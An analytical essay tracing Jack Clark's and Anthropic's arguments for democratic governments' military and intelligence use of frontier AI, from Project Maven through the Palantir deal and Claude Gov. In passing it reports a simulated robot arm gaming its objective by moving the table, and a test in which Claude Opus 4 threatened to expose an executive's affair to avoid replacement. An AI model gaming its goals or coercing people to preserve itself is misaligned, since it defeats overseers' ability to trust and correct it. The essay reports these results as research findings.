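# Jack Clark on the use of frontier AI for defense and national security by democracies

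## Clark's case for talking to militaries, 2018 to 2023

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, and was its head of policy for years. He argues that democratic governments, especially the United States, should adopt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for intelligence and defense. Anthropic has supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, when it formed a partnership with the data company Palantir. Some critics think military work contradicts the company's safety mission. Others think a supplier should not set limits on an elected government. Clark took up the subject at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. At the time, he was asking AI researchers to talk to armed forces about safety.

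Clark started as a technology journalist, covering neural networks for Bloomberg and distributed systems for The Register, according to *Jack Clark*, a profile by CSET, the Georgetown University research center where he later held a fellowship. By April 2018 he was strategy and communications director of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and he later became its policy director. His weekly newsletter, Import AI, had more than ten thousand readers that spring, according to a U.S. House of Representatives witness biography; Clark gives a figure of 70,000 on his website. In 2021 he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose stated mission is to ensure that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. Anthropic builds frontier models and sells access to them, so it has always combined safety work with commercial work.

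### Project Maven and the split in the industry

The US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, started Project Maven in 2017 to bring commercial AI into military intelligence. Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that American companies led the world in AI, while the country's armed forces and spy agencies lagged far behind them. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, wanted it to be the pilot that would spread AI through the rest of the department.

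Surveillance drones record far more video than analysts can watch. Maven's software classified images in the footage with deep learning, a technique that builds abstract representations of data through layers of processing. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who ran the technology program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Harshaw (2018) in *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet* that "the real value that drones bring to the table" for the military is persistent surveillance. Maven was therefore not a fully autonomous weapon, which would select and attack targets with no human decision. But Scharre also said the drones followed people and mapped terrorist networks, and that kind of analysis is close to targeting.

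Google signed a Maven contract in September 2017. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that by early April 2018 more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter saying "Google should not be in the business of war." According to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, the number of signers reached about 4,000 and a dozen people resigned. Google at first defended the project as a way to save lives and spare people tedious work. On June 1 its cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but still allowed for military work in cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

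Opinion outside Google divided along the same line. Academic researchers backed the protesters in an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* reported their main worry, that the legality of targeted killing was already in doubt and further automation would make such killing less accountable. *AI researchers should help with some military work*, an article CNAS posted in June 2018, took the other side.

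Matthew van der Merwe, a contributor to Clark's *Import AI*, wrote an item on Google's Maven decision, and Clark added a signed aside. He wondered how much of a role Google could now play in setting standards in the United States, since the Pentagon would see the company as "deeply partisan". A week later he observed that public companies rarely restrict themselves so abruptly. He did not say in either place whether Google had chosen rightly, but the aside shows that he was watching the influence a company gives up when it withdraws.

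He was also closer to the defense world than most of the protesters. In March 2018 CNAS launched a task force on AI and national security, and Clark joined it within weeks. CNAS (2018) listed the task force's chairs as Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Work had signed the memorandum that created Maven. CNAS (2021) still listed Clark as a member three years later. He had also spoken at a CNAS event on dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military applications, and had taken part in events with the Army Cyber Institute, a research center at West Point. These ties show contact and familiarity with the defense world, but little about whether he wanted AI companies to sell to the Pentagon.

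### What he told Congress, and what he told the strategists

On April 18, 2018, two weeks after the Google letter became public, Clark testified to a House subcommittee on information technology. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), covered ethical norms, the AI workforce, and the measurement of AI progress. He mentioned national security by name once, alongside health care and law enforcement in a list of the most sensitive uses government might make of AI. He concluded there that government should help write the norms for AI and then follow them itself.

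Clark put so much weight on norms because he thought "traditional arms control regimes or other policy tools are insufficient" for AI, as he said in the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018). The same technology that diagnoses tumors from x-rays, he wrote, can also train systems "to surveil or target individuals". It is software that spreads easily and runs on standard hardware, and people all over the world develop it. He was comfortable with defense agencies funding research. He held up as models a hacking competition by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a dataset release by the Pentagon's innovation unit, and he suggested further contests in drone navigation and control.

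The written testimony does not address Project Maven, weapons policy or whether an AI company should take a Pentagon contract, which was the loudest argument in the industry that month. Clark attached OpenAI's new Charter, which committed the organization to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter leaves open whether a defense contract would count as such a use. The approach also has a gap, because norms constrain the people who share them, and a norm that civilian researchers agree on among themselves would not obviously bind an army.

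Clark was more direct with a national security audience. His chapter in the Aspen Institute's *Technology and National Security* (2018) opens with a story that scientists close to the intelligence world like to tell. An agency pays analysts to label tanks in satellite images by country, then trains a classifier on the labeled images. The classifier scores 99.99 percent in testing but does worse than chance in the field. Weeks later the developers discover that one country's tanks had all sat under partial cloud with snow on the ground, so the system had learned to recognize weather. Clark names no agency and gives no date, and the story is best read as a parable.

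His other example came from OpenAI's own research. A simulated robot arm had to move a hockey puck to a given point on a table. Every graph indicated success, but the video showed that the arm was moving the table. The team fixed this by making the table weigh 200 tons, which is possible only in simulation. Clark argued that as systems take longer chains of actions learned without human oversight, they will fail in ways that are harder to anticipate. He added that a government that believes it is in a race will be tempted to "cut corners" on reliability, and he asked readers to imagine what "an AI-Chernobyl" might look like. By the end of 2018, he had therefore identified a specific military danger, that a government would deploy an unreliable system early because it feared a rival.

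### The podcast argument

In February 2019, Clark discussed how AI researchers should deal with militaries on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, alongside his OpenAI colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage. He said people in AI talked about militaries mainly in "value judgments about what we do or don't want militaries to do". His own interest was in preparing for when militaries "eventually decide to do something" with AI, whatever researchers think of it. He said the AI community should then be in a position to make that use safe, "in a way that actually makes sense to the militaries".

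Clark then described what could happen if nobody prepared, and researchers never spoke to militaries and in effect treated them as adversaries. Once the United States and China were building "highly autonomous drone swarms in the South China Sea", researchers would badly want their safety ideas used in those machines, but the militaries might not listen. Clark thought this could be "uniquely destabilizing" and that an arms race might suddenly harden as a result. He added that the field was already developing stigmas about what people could say on such subjects.

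Clark also acknowledged that if researchers talk to militaries, "there's a lot of information that could leak over to them". He called the field's reluctance a reasonable hypothesis and said he recognized the concern. His employer, OpenAI, had announced the language model GPT-2 that same day and was withholding the full version for fear of misuse. Clark was therefore asking for more openness toward armed forces while OpenAI was being less open with the public. These positions are consistent only if researchers can separate knowledge that makes a system safer from knowledge that makes it more capable. Sometimes they can, as with a test that would expose the tank classifier's dependence on snow, which gives an army little it could misuse. But knowing how to make a drone swarm reliable also helps a military build one worth deploying.

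The factual premise of Clark's argument has held up well, since Maven grew after Google left it. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses its main platform, and that it has supported operations against Iran. The protest changed Google's conduct but had little effect on the military's course. The argument is weaker in assuming that contact leads to influence. Clark feared that militaries would ignore strangers, which is plausible, but they also ignore people they know, and an army in the kind of race he described at Aspen has a strong motive to ignore advice that slows it down.

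The argument also supports much less than a sales contract. On the podcast, Clark described researchers talking to militaries and offering safety ideas for them to build into their own platforms. If a military is going to build the swarm anyway, this advice makes the swarm safer and adds little to its power. Supplying the AI adds to its power directly, so "they will do it anyway" justifies a sale only if the military would otherwise get something about as capable and less safe from someone else. The leak objection is also stronger against a sale, because a supplier hands over capability on purpose. The example also involves two militaries, and an American company can sell to only one of them, while published safety methods can reach both.

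There is a reasonable case for supplying militaries with AI, and some of it can be built from Clark's own premises. He told another House committee in June 2019 that AI reflects "the inherent biases of the people and institutions that built it" (Clark 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). If so, it matters who builds the military's systems, and a careful developer might reasonably prefer to build them rather than leave the work to a careless one. A supplier also knows its own model's weaknesses better than any outside adviser, and it can write conditions into a contract. But unlike an adviser, it has a paying customer it would rather not lose. The 2019 argument is a good case for advising militaries but at most the beginning of a case for supplying them, and Clark did not present it as more than that.

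### The United Nations briefing

Four years later, Clark represented a company with its own frontier model. On July 18, 2023, he briefed the UN Security Council alongside Secretary-General António Guterres and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United Kingdom had called the meeting, which Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described as the Council's first formal meeting on AI.

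Clark told the Council, "We cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors," according to the text on his website, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023). He argued that companies had the computers, data and capital, so they would keep defining the technology unless governments built their own capacity. He warned about misuse, since a system that helps with biology may also help someone construct a biological weapon. He also warned that AI is unpredictable, and compared its developers to people building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of human labor that a narrow class of actors could make and sell at the speed of a computer, which would give those actors political leverage.

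His request to governments was narrower than that diagnosis. He asked them to invest in ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, misuse and safety flaws. He said there were no standards for such tests, which left companies knowing far more than the officials who were supposed to oversee them. AppleMagazine's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023) gave the speech a blunter headline than its text supports, since Clark's point was that good evaluations would let companies earn trust. Clark was an executive at one of these companies, and officials who rely on them to design the tests may get tests that suit the companies. He named regulatory capture as a risk if governments failed to invest.

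In a preface to the published text, he went further and wrote that solving safety without solving the concentration of power could leave society so unstable that the safety "may not mean much". He knew some people in the field found this controversial.

Military AI was a minor part of the speech. Clark mentioned autonomous fighter pilots that beat humans in simulations, and software that analyzes satellite imagery, as signs of the technology's progress. He asked the Council, "Who should have access to this power?" but did not say whether armed forces should, and he did not urge any government to adopt AI for defense. His call for state capacity could support such a policy, but a government that buys access to a company's model can only use it, while development stays in private hands. His view of oversight had also changed since the 2019 podcast, when he wanted researchers close enough to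 militaries to restrain what they built. He now wanted governments strong enough to restrain the companies.

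## The 2024 government agreements and the objections to them

In June 2024, less than a year after Clark briefed the Security Council, Anthropic offered its models to US intelligence agencies. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a later lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies, the company began work in 2023 on the partnerships and approvals it needed for US government customers. That was also the year Clark asked diplomats to build up their governments' ability to test AI.

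### The June 2024 offer

Anthropic offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through two Amazon Web Services (AWS) channels: the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalog from which intelligence agencies buy software, and AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work. Haiku and Sonnet were the two smaller models in the Claude 3 family. The offer did not include Anthropic's more capable models, the larger Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

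Most of the uses Anthropic suggested were civilian, such as answering citizens' questions, reviewing documents and writing training scenarios. Intelligence work needed an exception to the Usage Policy, Anthropic's public rules on what customers may do with Claude. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6, forbade every customer to track a person's location or communications without consent, which is much of what an intelligence agency does.

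The same document got around this problem by allowing Anthropic to sign contracts with some government agencies that adapt the rules to each agency's mission and legal powers, as long as Anthropic itself considered the remaining limits and safeguards good enough. Under these contractual exceptions, the Usage Policy is the default, and a contract relaxes part of it for one agency while the rest still applies. On a support page about the exceptions, Anthropic added that it would consider, among other things, how willing an agency was to keep talking with the company.

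The exceptions Anthropic described in June allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent or deter it. The company kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

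That list of bans omitted domestic surveillance, though Anthropic included it on the support page. The omission probably meant little, because the June exception covered only foreign intelligence and Anthropic said that all its other restrictions remained, which would include the general ban on tracking people without consent. Gizmodo later reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the Usage Policy still restricted domestic surveillance while agencies used Claude for national security work. But a ban that readers have to infer is weaker than an explicit one, and this ban later became one of the two restrictions that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed.

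The line between analysis and weapons was harder to draw. In Anthropic's example of early warning, analysts spot a military buildup and diplomats step in, but a commander could use the same analysis to decide where to strike. The Usage Policy did forbid "battlefield management applications", but it listed them in its section on surveillance and law enforcement, as an example of tracking people without consent. An exception for foreign intelligence relaxes that rule. A report on the location of an enemy unit could be permitted analysis when Claude writes it and part of a targeting decision an hour later. Nothing Anthropic published in June explained how it would treat such a case.

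### The AI Safety Level limit

Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a level defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities. For example, it may give information about biological weapons, but the information is either too unreliable to be of much use or available through a search engine. ASL-3 is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act with a low level of autonomy. The limit was a sensible precaution because Anthropic relaxed its rules only for models it did not consider capable of helping cause a catastrophe.

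The limit was also bound to come under pressure as models became more capable. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2, so for a time the company could have given agencies a new model without breaking the limit.

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the limit after that. The Usage Policy does not show whether it did, because the 2024 text did not include the limit. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent restriction to ASL-2. That does not prove Anthropic dropped the limit, since the version on classified networks may differ from the newest public one. The limit was the only published condition that tied the exceptions to how dangerous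 a model was, so Anthropic ought to say whether it still applies.

### The partnership with Palantir and Amazon

On November 7, 2024, Palantir announced that it, Anthropic and AWS would give US intelligence and defense agencies access to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Officials would use Claude alongside their own data in Palantir's AI Platform, which ran in a secure environment that Palantir also supplied. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, a service for running AI models.

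Palantir's environment was accredited at Impact Level 6. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) described this as the Defense Department's level for systems whose data is critical to national security, up to one step below top secret. In practice that means material classified as "secret". The accreditation covers how well a system protects its data, not whether a language model's answers are accurate or what officials may do with them.

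Few companies have this accreditation, which largely explains the deal. Axios observed in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* that firms already used to the government's contracting requirements had an advantage in the rush to bring AI into Washington. Anthropic could reach classified users through Palantir without first building its own accredited environment. The arrangement also put two other companies, Palantir and Amazon, between Anthropic and the officials using its models.

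According to Palantir, officials would use Claude to process large amounts of complex data, find patterns and trends, and review and prepare documents. Claude would also help them make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". That last phrase suggests a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or makes a decision before it takes effect. But this description, from a press release, does not specify how closely anyone would check Claude's work when time was short. The 2024 Usage Policy required review by a qualified professional in uses Anthropic called high-risk, which included medicine, insurance and hiring but not intelligence or military work. Any such requirement for an analyst would have had to come from the contract or the agency's own rules.

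Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude and Palantir's platform, to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. He said the companies were now bringing the same advantage to "the U.S. government and its allies". The example shows the speed agencies stood to gain, but unlike a mispriced insurance policy, an intelligence error that contributes to a strike cannot be corrected later.

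Claude may not have been the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, though Scientific American has said that, by public accounts, it was. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in October, a month before the announcement, an official at US Central Command had described a chatbot called CentGPT that her team ran on a secret network. Gizmodo noted that Palantir had said in August it would offer Microsoft's language models to military and intelligence customers. Meta had opened its Llama models to defense agencies, and OpenAI was also looking for defense work.

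These alternatives matter because the argument Clark left unfinished in his 2019 podcast interview supports a sale only if the military would otherwise get a comparable but less safe system. By late 2024 it was largely true that the military could get a comparable system elsewhere. President Biden had just issued a memorandum to speed up the government's use of AI for national security, and several suppliers were competing for the work. Whether their systems would be less safe was a matter of judgment. Neither Anthropic nor Palantir offered evidence in the announcement that Claude would make fewer dangerous mistakes in intelligence work than a rival model.

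### Who made the case

No 2024 defense of either agreement by Clark has been found, although his weekly newsletter may contain one. Other people made the public case for the agreements. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said in Palantir's release that the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified environments. She said Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis" and make departments more efficient.

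Jensen described a product but did not say why a company founded to make AI safe should have this customer. Anthropic had come closer to a political argument in June, when it said that AI could change how "elected governments serve their constituents and promote peace and security". The word "elected" implies that a democracy has a better claim to the technology than a dictatorship does. The company did not develop the point or say what it would do if an elected government used Claude badly.

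### The charge of hypocrisy

The Palantir announcement drew immediate criticism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, accused Anthropic of hypocrisy and mocked its professed concern about existential risks to humanity. Futurism wrote that the alliance "feels at odds" with the company's claim to put safety first.

Palantir's other military work strengthened the charge. In May 2024 the company had won a $480 million deal to work on a prototype of the Maven Smart System for the US Army, which Gizmodo described as an AI system for identifying and targeting enemies. The system grew out of Project Maven, which Google had left six years earlier. Anthropic's agreement did not by itself put Claude into a targeting system, and its published terms forbade applying Claude to the use of weapons. But Anthropic had chosen to enter classified work through a company whose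 main military product was close to what those terms prohibited.

Whether this was hypocrisy depends on what Anthropic means by safety. In an online discussion among effective altruists, whose movement has long funded and staffed work on AI risk, one critic concluded that Anthropic wanted to prevent unintended harm from AI and was much less concerned with harm that its users intended. That description fits one tradition in AI safety, which focuses mainly on systems that escape human control. A company in that tradition can supply an intelligence agency without contradicting itself. But Anthropic had described its goals more broadly. Its Usage Policy mostly lists harms that people might commit on purpose, and Clark had told the Security Council in 2023 that misuse was one of the main dangers.

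The same critic pointed out that militaries already used AI to generate targets faster than people could, apparently with little oversight. The critic conceded that most of Claude's work would probably be routine, but said Anthropic could not guarantee this, especially on hardware it did not control and could not inspect.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered the critics in his own name. He disclosed that he worked there and had shown the company his post before publishing it. He said he thought the deal was good and that Anthropic had been open with its staff about it. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously has to deal with the US government, and that trying to keep the government from using AI is not a workable plan. He thought people should take great care before crossing some lines, but that intelligence analysis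 was well short of them.

Hubinger also warned against giving AI safety too many goals. He borrowed the term "everything bagel" from the journalist Ezra Klein, who had used it to criticize liberal policies that try to achieve so much that they fail at their main purpose. Hubinger thought a safety movement that also tried to prevent every possible government misuse of AI could lose its focus on preventing catastrophe.

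This is a good answer to the view that any defense work betrays a safety mission. A commenter who often criticized Anthropic agreed with most of it and doubted that catastrophic risk would come through intelligence analysis. Another objection is that models trained for killing or for outwitting enemies might become more dangerous in general. That objection was weak against the 2024 deal, which supplied models Anthropic already sold to businesses. It is stronger against Claude Gov, the versions Anthropic later built for national security agencies and made less likely to refuse their requests.

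Hubinger was less convincing on the need to engage with the government, because Anthropic could engage without selling to it. According to its complaint, Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a top secret environment. That year it also gave the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through both projects, the company worked closely with officials on the risks that concerned Hubinger. Most critics were asking whether Anthropic should be the one to supply the government with AI, not proposing that the government go without it. One participant in the discussion expected that a refusal would only lead the National Security Agency to build its own models. Another thought procurement might delay military AI by two years or more. The case for supplying Claude depends heavily on which of them was right, but nobody had much evidence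 either way.

His bagel argument is also hard to reconcile with Clark's warning, in the preface to his Security Council speech, that safety might not mean much if power became too concentrated. A government could concentrate power by using AI to watch or manipulate people. If Clark was right, government misuse is a central part of the safety problem, and Anthropic cannot treat it as an extra.

### Terms that outsiders cannot check

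Hubinger's reply did not address the most practical objection, that outsiders could not see all the exceptions or check whether agencies kept to them. When one critic complained that nothing in the announcement limited the deal to intelligence analysis, an Anthropic employee said they had confirmed internally that the Palantir partnership was under the June terms, and quoted the support page. This assurance was useful, but it came from one employee, concerned a contract the public could not read, and covered only that partnership. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had introduced foreign intelligence analysis on that page with the words "for example", which does not rule out other exceptions.

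Later evidence supports the critics' reading. In June 2024 Anthropic publicly kept its ban on "malicious" cyber operations, but in 2026 it told the court that Claude's defense uses included supporting military operations and writing software for "offensive and defensive cyber operations". Anthropic may not consider a lawful attack on an enemy's network malicious, in which case the ban was always narrower than it sounded, or it may have broadened the permitted uses later. A reader of the 2024 announcement would not have expected either. The clause that lets Anthropic write new exceptions remains unchanged in its current *Usage Policy*.

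Critics also questioned how the restrictions would be enforced. Anthropic normally monitors how customers use Claude and can suspend those who break the rules, but monitoring is much harder on a classified network that another company runs. Critics doubted that a contract alone would restrain an intelligence agency, citing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. The scope of a ban may also be legally unclear. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were working out what illegal surveillance of Americans means.

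Anthropic has since conceded much of this. In its complaint, it said the Usage Policy gave it no "special capabilities to control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations. Anthropic had a motive to play down its influence, since the Pentagon was treating that influence as a danger. But the statement fits what critics had inferred from the arrangement in 2024.

They had proposed two remedies. Anthropic could promise to publish every exception it granted, and it could have a few employees review how agencies used Claude. The first looks feasible, because a company can name a category of permitted work without revealing any operation. The second is harder but conceivable, since some Anthropic employees hold security clearances. An agency would still have good reason to resist it, because few governments would want a supplier's staff reading their intelligence queries and deciding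 which ones were acceptable.

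## What Clark asked of Congress in 2025

Clark made the case for military adoption himself on June 25, 2025, when he testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He appeared as Anthropic's head of policy and mostly said "we", so the positions were the company's as well as his own. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told the committee that America can win the race to build powerful AI. He called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because the country also has to get safety right. On the 2019 podcast he had wanted researchers to advise militaries, and he now asked federal agencies, especially in national security, to buy AI and adopt it much faster.

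### From democratic values to military adoption

Clark started from the claim that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. He said AI from democracies would be better for all of humanity, while AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its individual builders wanted. This claim distinguishes AI by type of government, whereas his 2019 version was about the people and institutions behind a system and could also apply to a careless company in a free country.

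Anthropic's own tests give the claim some support. The company had R1, a model from China's DeepSeek, moderate online content with minimal instructions, and its ratings followed known Communist Party restrictions. R1 was also harsher on posts that criticized human rights violations in other countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. But Clark described another test that weakens the claim. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. No American developer wanted this behavior, so AI built in a free society does not automatically have that society's values.

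The urgency came from Clark's forecast that someone could build powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by late 2026 or early 2027. He had given *Politico* the same dates that spring. Simon Willison, who quoted the *Politico* interview on his blog, said he tends to ignore such statements from labs that are raising money and lobbying, though he took Clark more seriously than most. Evidence since then has supported the forecast more than Willison's suspicion. In 2026 Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. One Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, but it was still much weaker than people at choosing which problems to work on.

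Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that safety would not slow America down, according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). When Representative Dusty Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict, Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had made people more willing to buy cars, and that reliable AI would sell better too. Another witness, the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" cost speed. Representative Ro Khanna later asked whether outsiders should have to verify high-risk AI. Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too early for a mandate. That answer is hard to reconcile with the one he gave Johnson. The car comparison also fits military AI poorly, because a driver who buys a safer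 car protects himself, while the people a military system harms by mistake are usually not the ones who bought it.

A country can lead in building AI while its government is slow to adopt it, so intelligence agencies need a separate reason to use it. Clark offered two. Agencies would respond faster to threats, and they would learn how the technology works, including how adversaries "might exploit similar systems for asymmetric warfare". He said this knowledge would strengthen "both defensive capabilities and offensive preparedness". "Offensive preparedness" most naturally means readiness to attack, but he did not say whether he meant hacking, strike planning or something else. The phrase appears only in the addendum to his written testimony. In his opening statement he spoke of faster responses and better understanding.

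The second reason is better, because an agency that never uses AI would be slow to notice failures like the tank classifier's in Clark's 2018 parable. But agencies can learn a good deal from laboratory tests without using a model in live operations, and Clark was also asking Congress to pay for government testing.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled that Clark had given Claude his diary entries from after his child's birth and asked it what he was leaving out. Clark answered that such predictions were sometimes accurate, and that this was why American intelligence services needed to make the most of the technology. A system that can infer what a diarist left out could do the same with a citizen's private messages. Clark did not mention any limit on that use in his answer.

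### Claude Gov

Clark's main example of successful adoption was Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic had announced earlier in June. He told the committee that they were in use across all 18 US intelligence agencies. He said they refused less often when working with classified information and better understood intelligence and defense documents. They were also better at languages and dialects important to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. He gave no figures on how many analysts used them or how often they made mistakes.

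The range of uses had grown since 2024, when Anthropic's published example of its contractual exceptions was foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) also listed "strategic planning and operational support". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the models as saying they could run in top secret environments. Palantir's 2024 environment went only up to the secret level.

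An intelligence agency can reasonably want fewer refusals. A model trained for the public may refuse to process a document because it is marked secret or describes a bomb, and that makes the model useless to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. But refusals are also one of the few safeguards that still work on a network Anthropic cannot monitor. Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement included no results.

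On the day of the launch, Amodei argued in the New York Times that the public should not have to hope AI companies behave responsibly, and that the government should require them to disclose how they test their models (The Washington Times, 2025). Anthropic could apply the same standard to Claude Gov by publishing at least an outline of its tests.

### Faster buying

Clark blamed slow adoption largely on procurement. The government reviews a cloud service's security before agencies can use it. FedRAMP handles these reviews for civilian agencies, and the Defense Information Systems Agency handles them for the Pentagon. Clark said the reviews started again with each new version of a model. He wanted reviewers to approve a "model family" once, so that later versions wouldn't need a new authorization.

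Suppose a lab releases a new version of a model every four months, and each version needs a nine-month review before an agency can use it. Version 1 comes out in January and reaches the agency in October, a month after version 3 is released. Version 2 reaches the agency the following February, a month after version 4 is released. The agency is always two or three versions behind, even if every review finishes on time. If reviewers approved the whole model family in October, the agency could have version 3 that month and version 4 on the day of its release.

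Clark also wanted agencies to buy directly from AI labs, saying that intermediaries added 4 to 24 months to a purchase. He proposed separating AI services from hardware in federal budgets, which often bundle the two, because agencies pay for AI by subscription. His most ambitious proposal was for the government to identify every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to that work, in effect giving every government worker an AI assistant.

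Clark's own estimate of America's lead supports this argument. Anthropic judged DeepSeek's models to be about six months behind the US frontier. American agencies that wait a year for each new model get little use from that lead, because their models may be weaker than those a Chinese agency can get from DeepSeek today.

His test results also show the risk of approving whole families. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 out of 100 in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80 three months later. A security review mainly covers how a service protects data, which may change little between versions even if the model's abilities change a great deal. A sensible reform would be to approve the data protections once and quickly test how each new version behaves. Clark asked for more government testing elsewhere in his testimony,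 but he did not make it a condition of family approval.

Anthropic stood to profit from these changes. Amodei later wrote that the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement the month after the hearing. Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark about conflicts of interest, but she focused on Anthropic staff's ties to the Biden administration and to the funder Open Philanthropy. Clark answered that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". The reforms could still be good, since slow procurement hurts every supplier and the agencies themselves.

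### The DeepSeek tests

Clark's clearest evidence about safety came from a test on biological weapons. Anthropic asked R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which experts had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but the Claude models in this test answered about half of them.

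The test was small, and Anthropic ran it on a competitor, but the gap is wide and suggests that DeepSeek had put much less work into refusals. It is less clear how much danger this created. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee that September, Clark (2025) said the R1 models' capabilities did not create "materially new national security risks". R1 was well behind Claude on most of Anthropic's biology tests, although it beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weaponization.

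These results support testing foreign models and keeping DeepSeek out of American government systems, but they give much less support to military adoption of Claude. A refusal test measures whether a model will help a stranger who may want to build a weapon. An army needs to know whether the model reads intelligence reports correctly and whether officers notice when it is wrong. A model could refuse all 24 questions and still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The comparison is even less useful for judging Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less often in classified work.

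### Norms for military use

Representative Seth Moulton asked the witnesses which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable, but ran out of time before Clark could reply. In September Clark answered that "all uses of AI" should keep a human in the loop for high-risk decisions in areas vital to public welfare. On Claude Gov, he wrote that human oversight was an important safeguard "at the present state of the technology's development". He also wanted developers to be open about what their models can do, and the government to set standards for testing them.

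Clark was honest to qualify his commitment by the present state of the technology, since nobody knows how reliable these systems will become. But the qualifier also makes the commitment temporary, and he did not say what evidence would end it. He also did not say which military decisions count as high-risk, or mention fully autonomous weapons. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and the third witness, had been more specific at the hearing. He named autonomous weapons as an area that needs rules and pointed to an existing Pentagon directive on them.

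Moulton also asked how the United States could get other countries to accept such norms. Clark proposed three steps. The United States should set an example by adopting AI responsibly for national security. Congress should permanently authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Congress should also preserve America's "bargaining position" by strengthening export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The first step is weak because Claude Gov runs on classified networks, so other governments can see that America is adopting AI but not how carefully.

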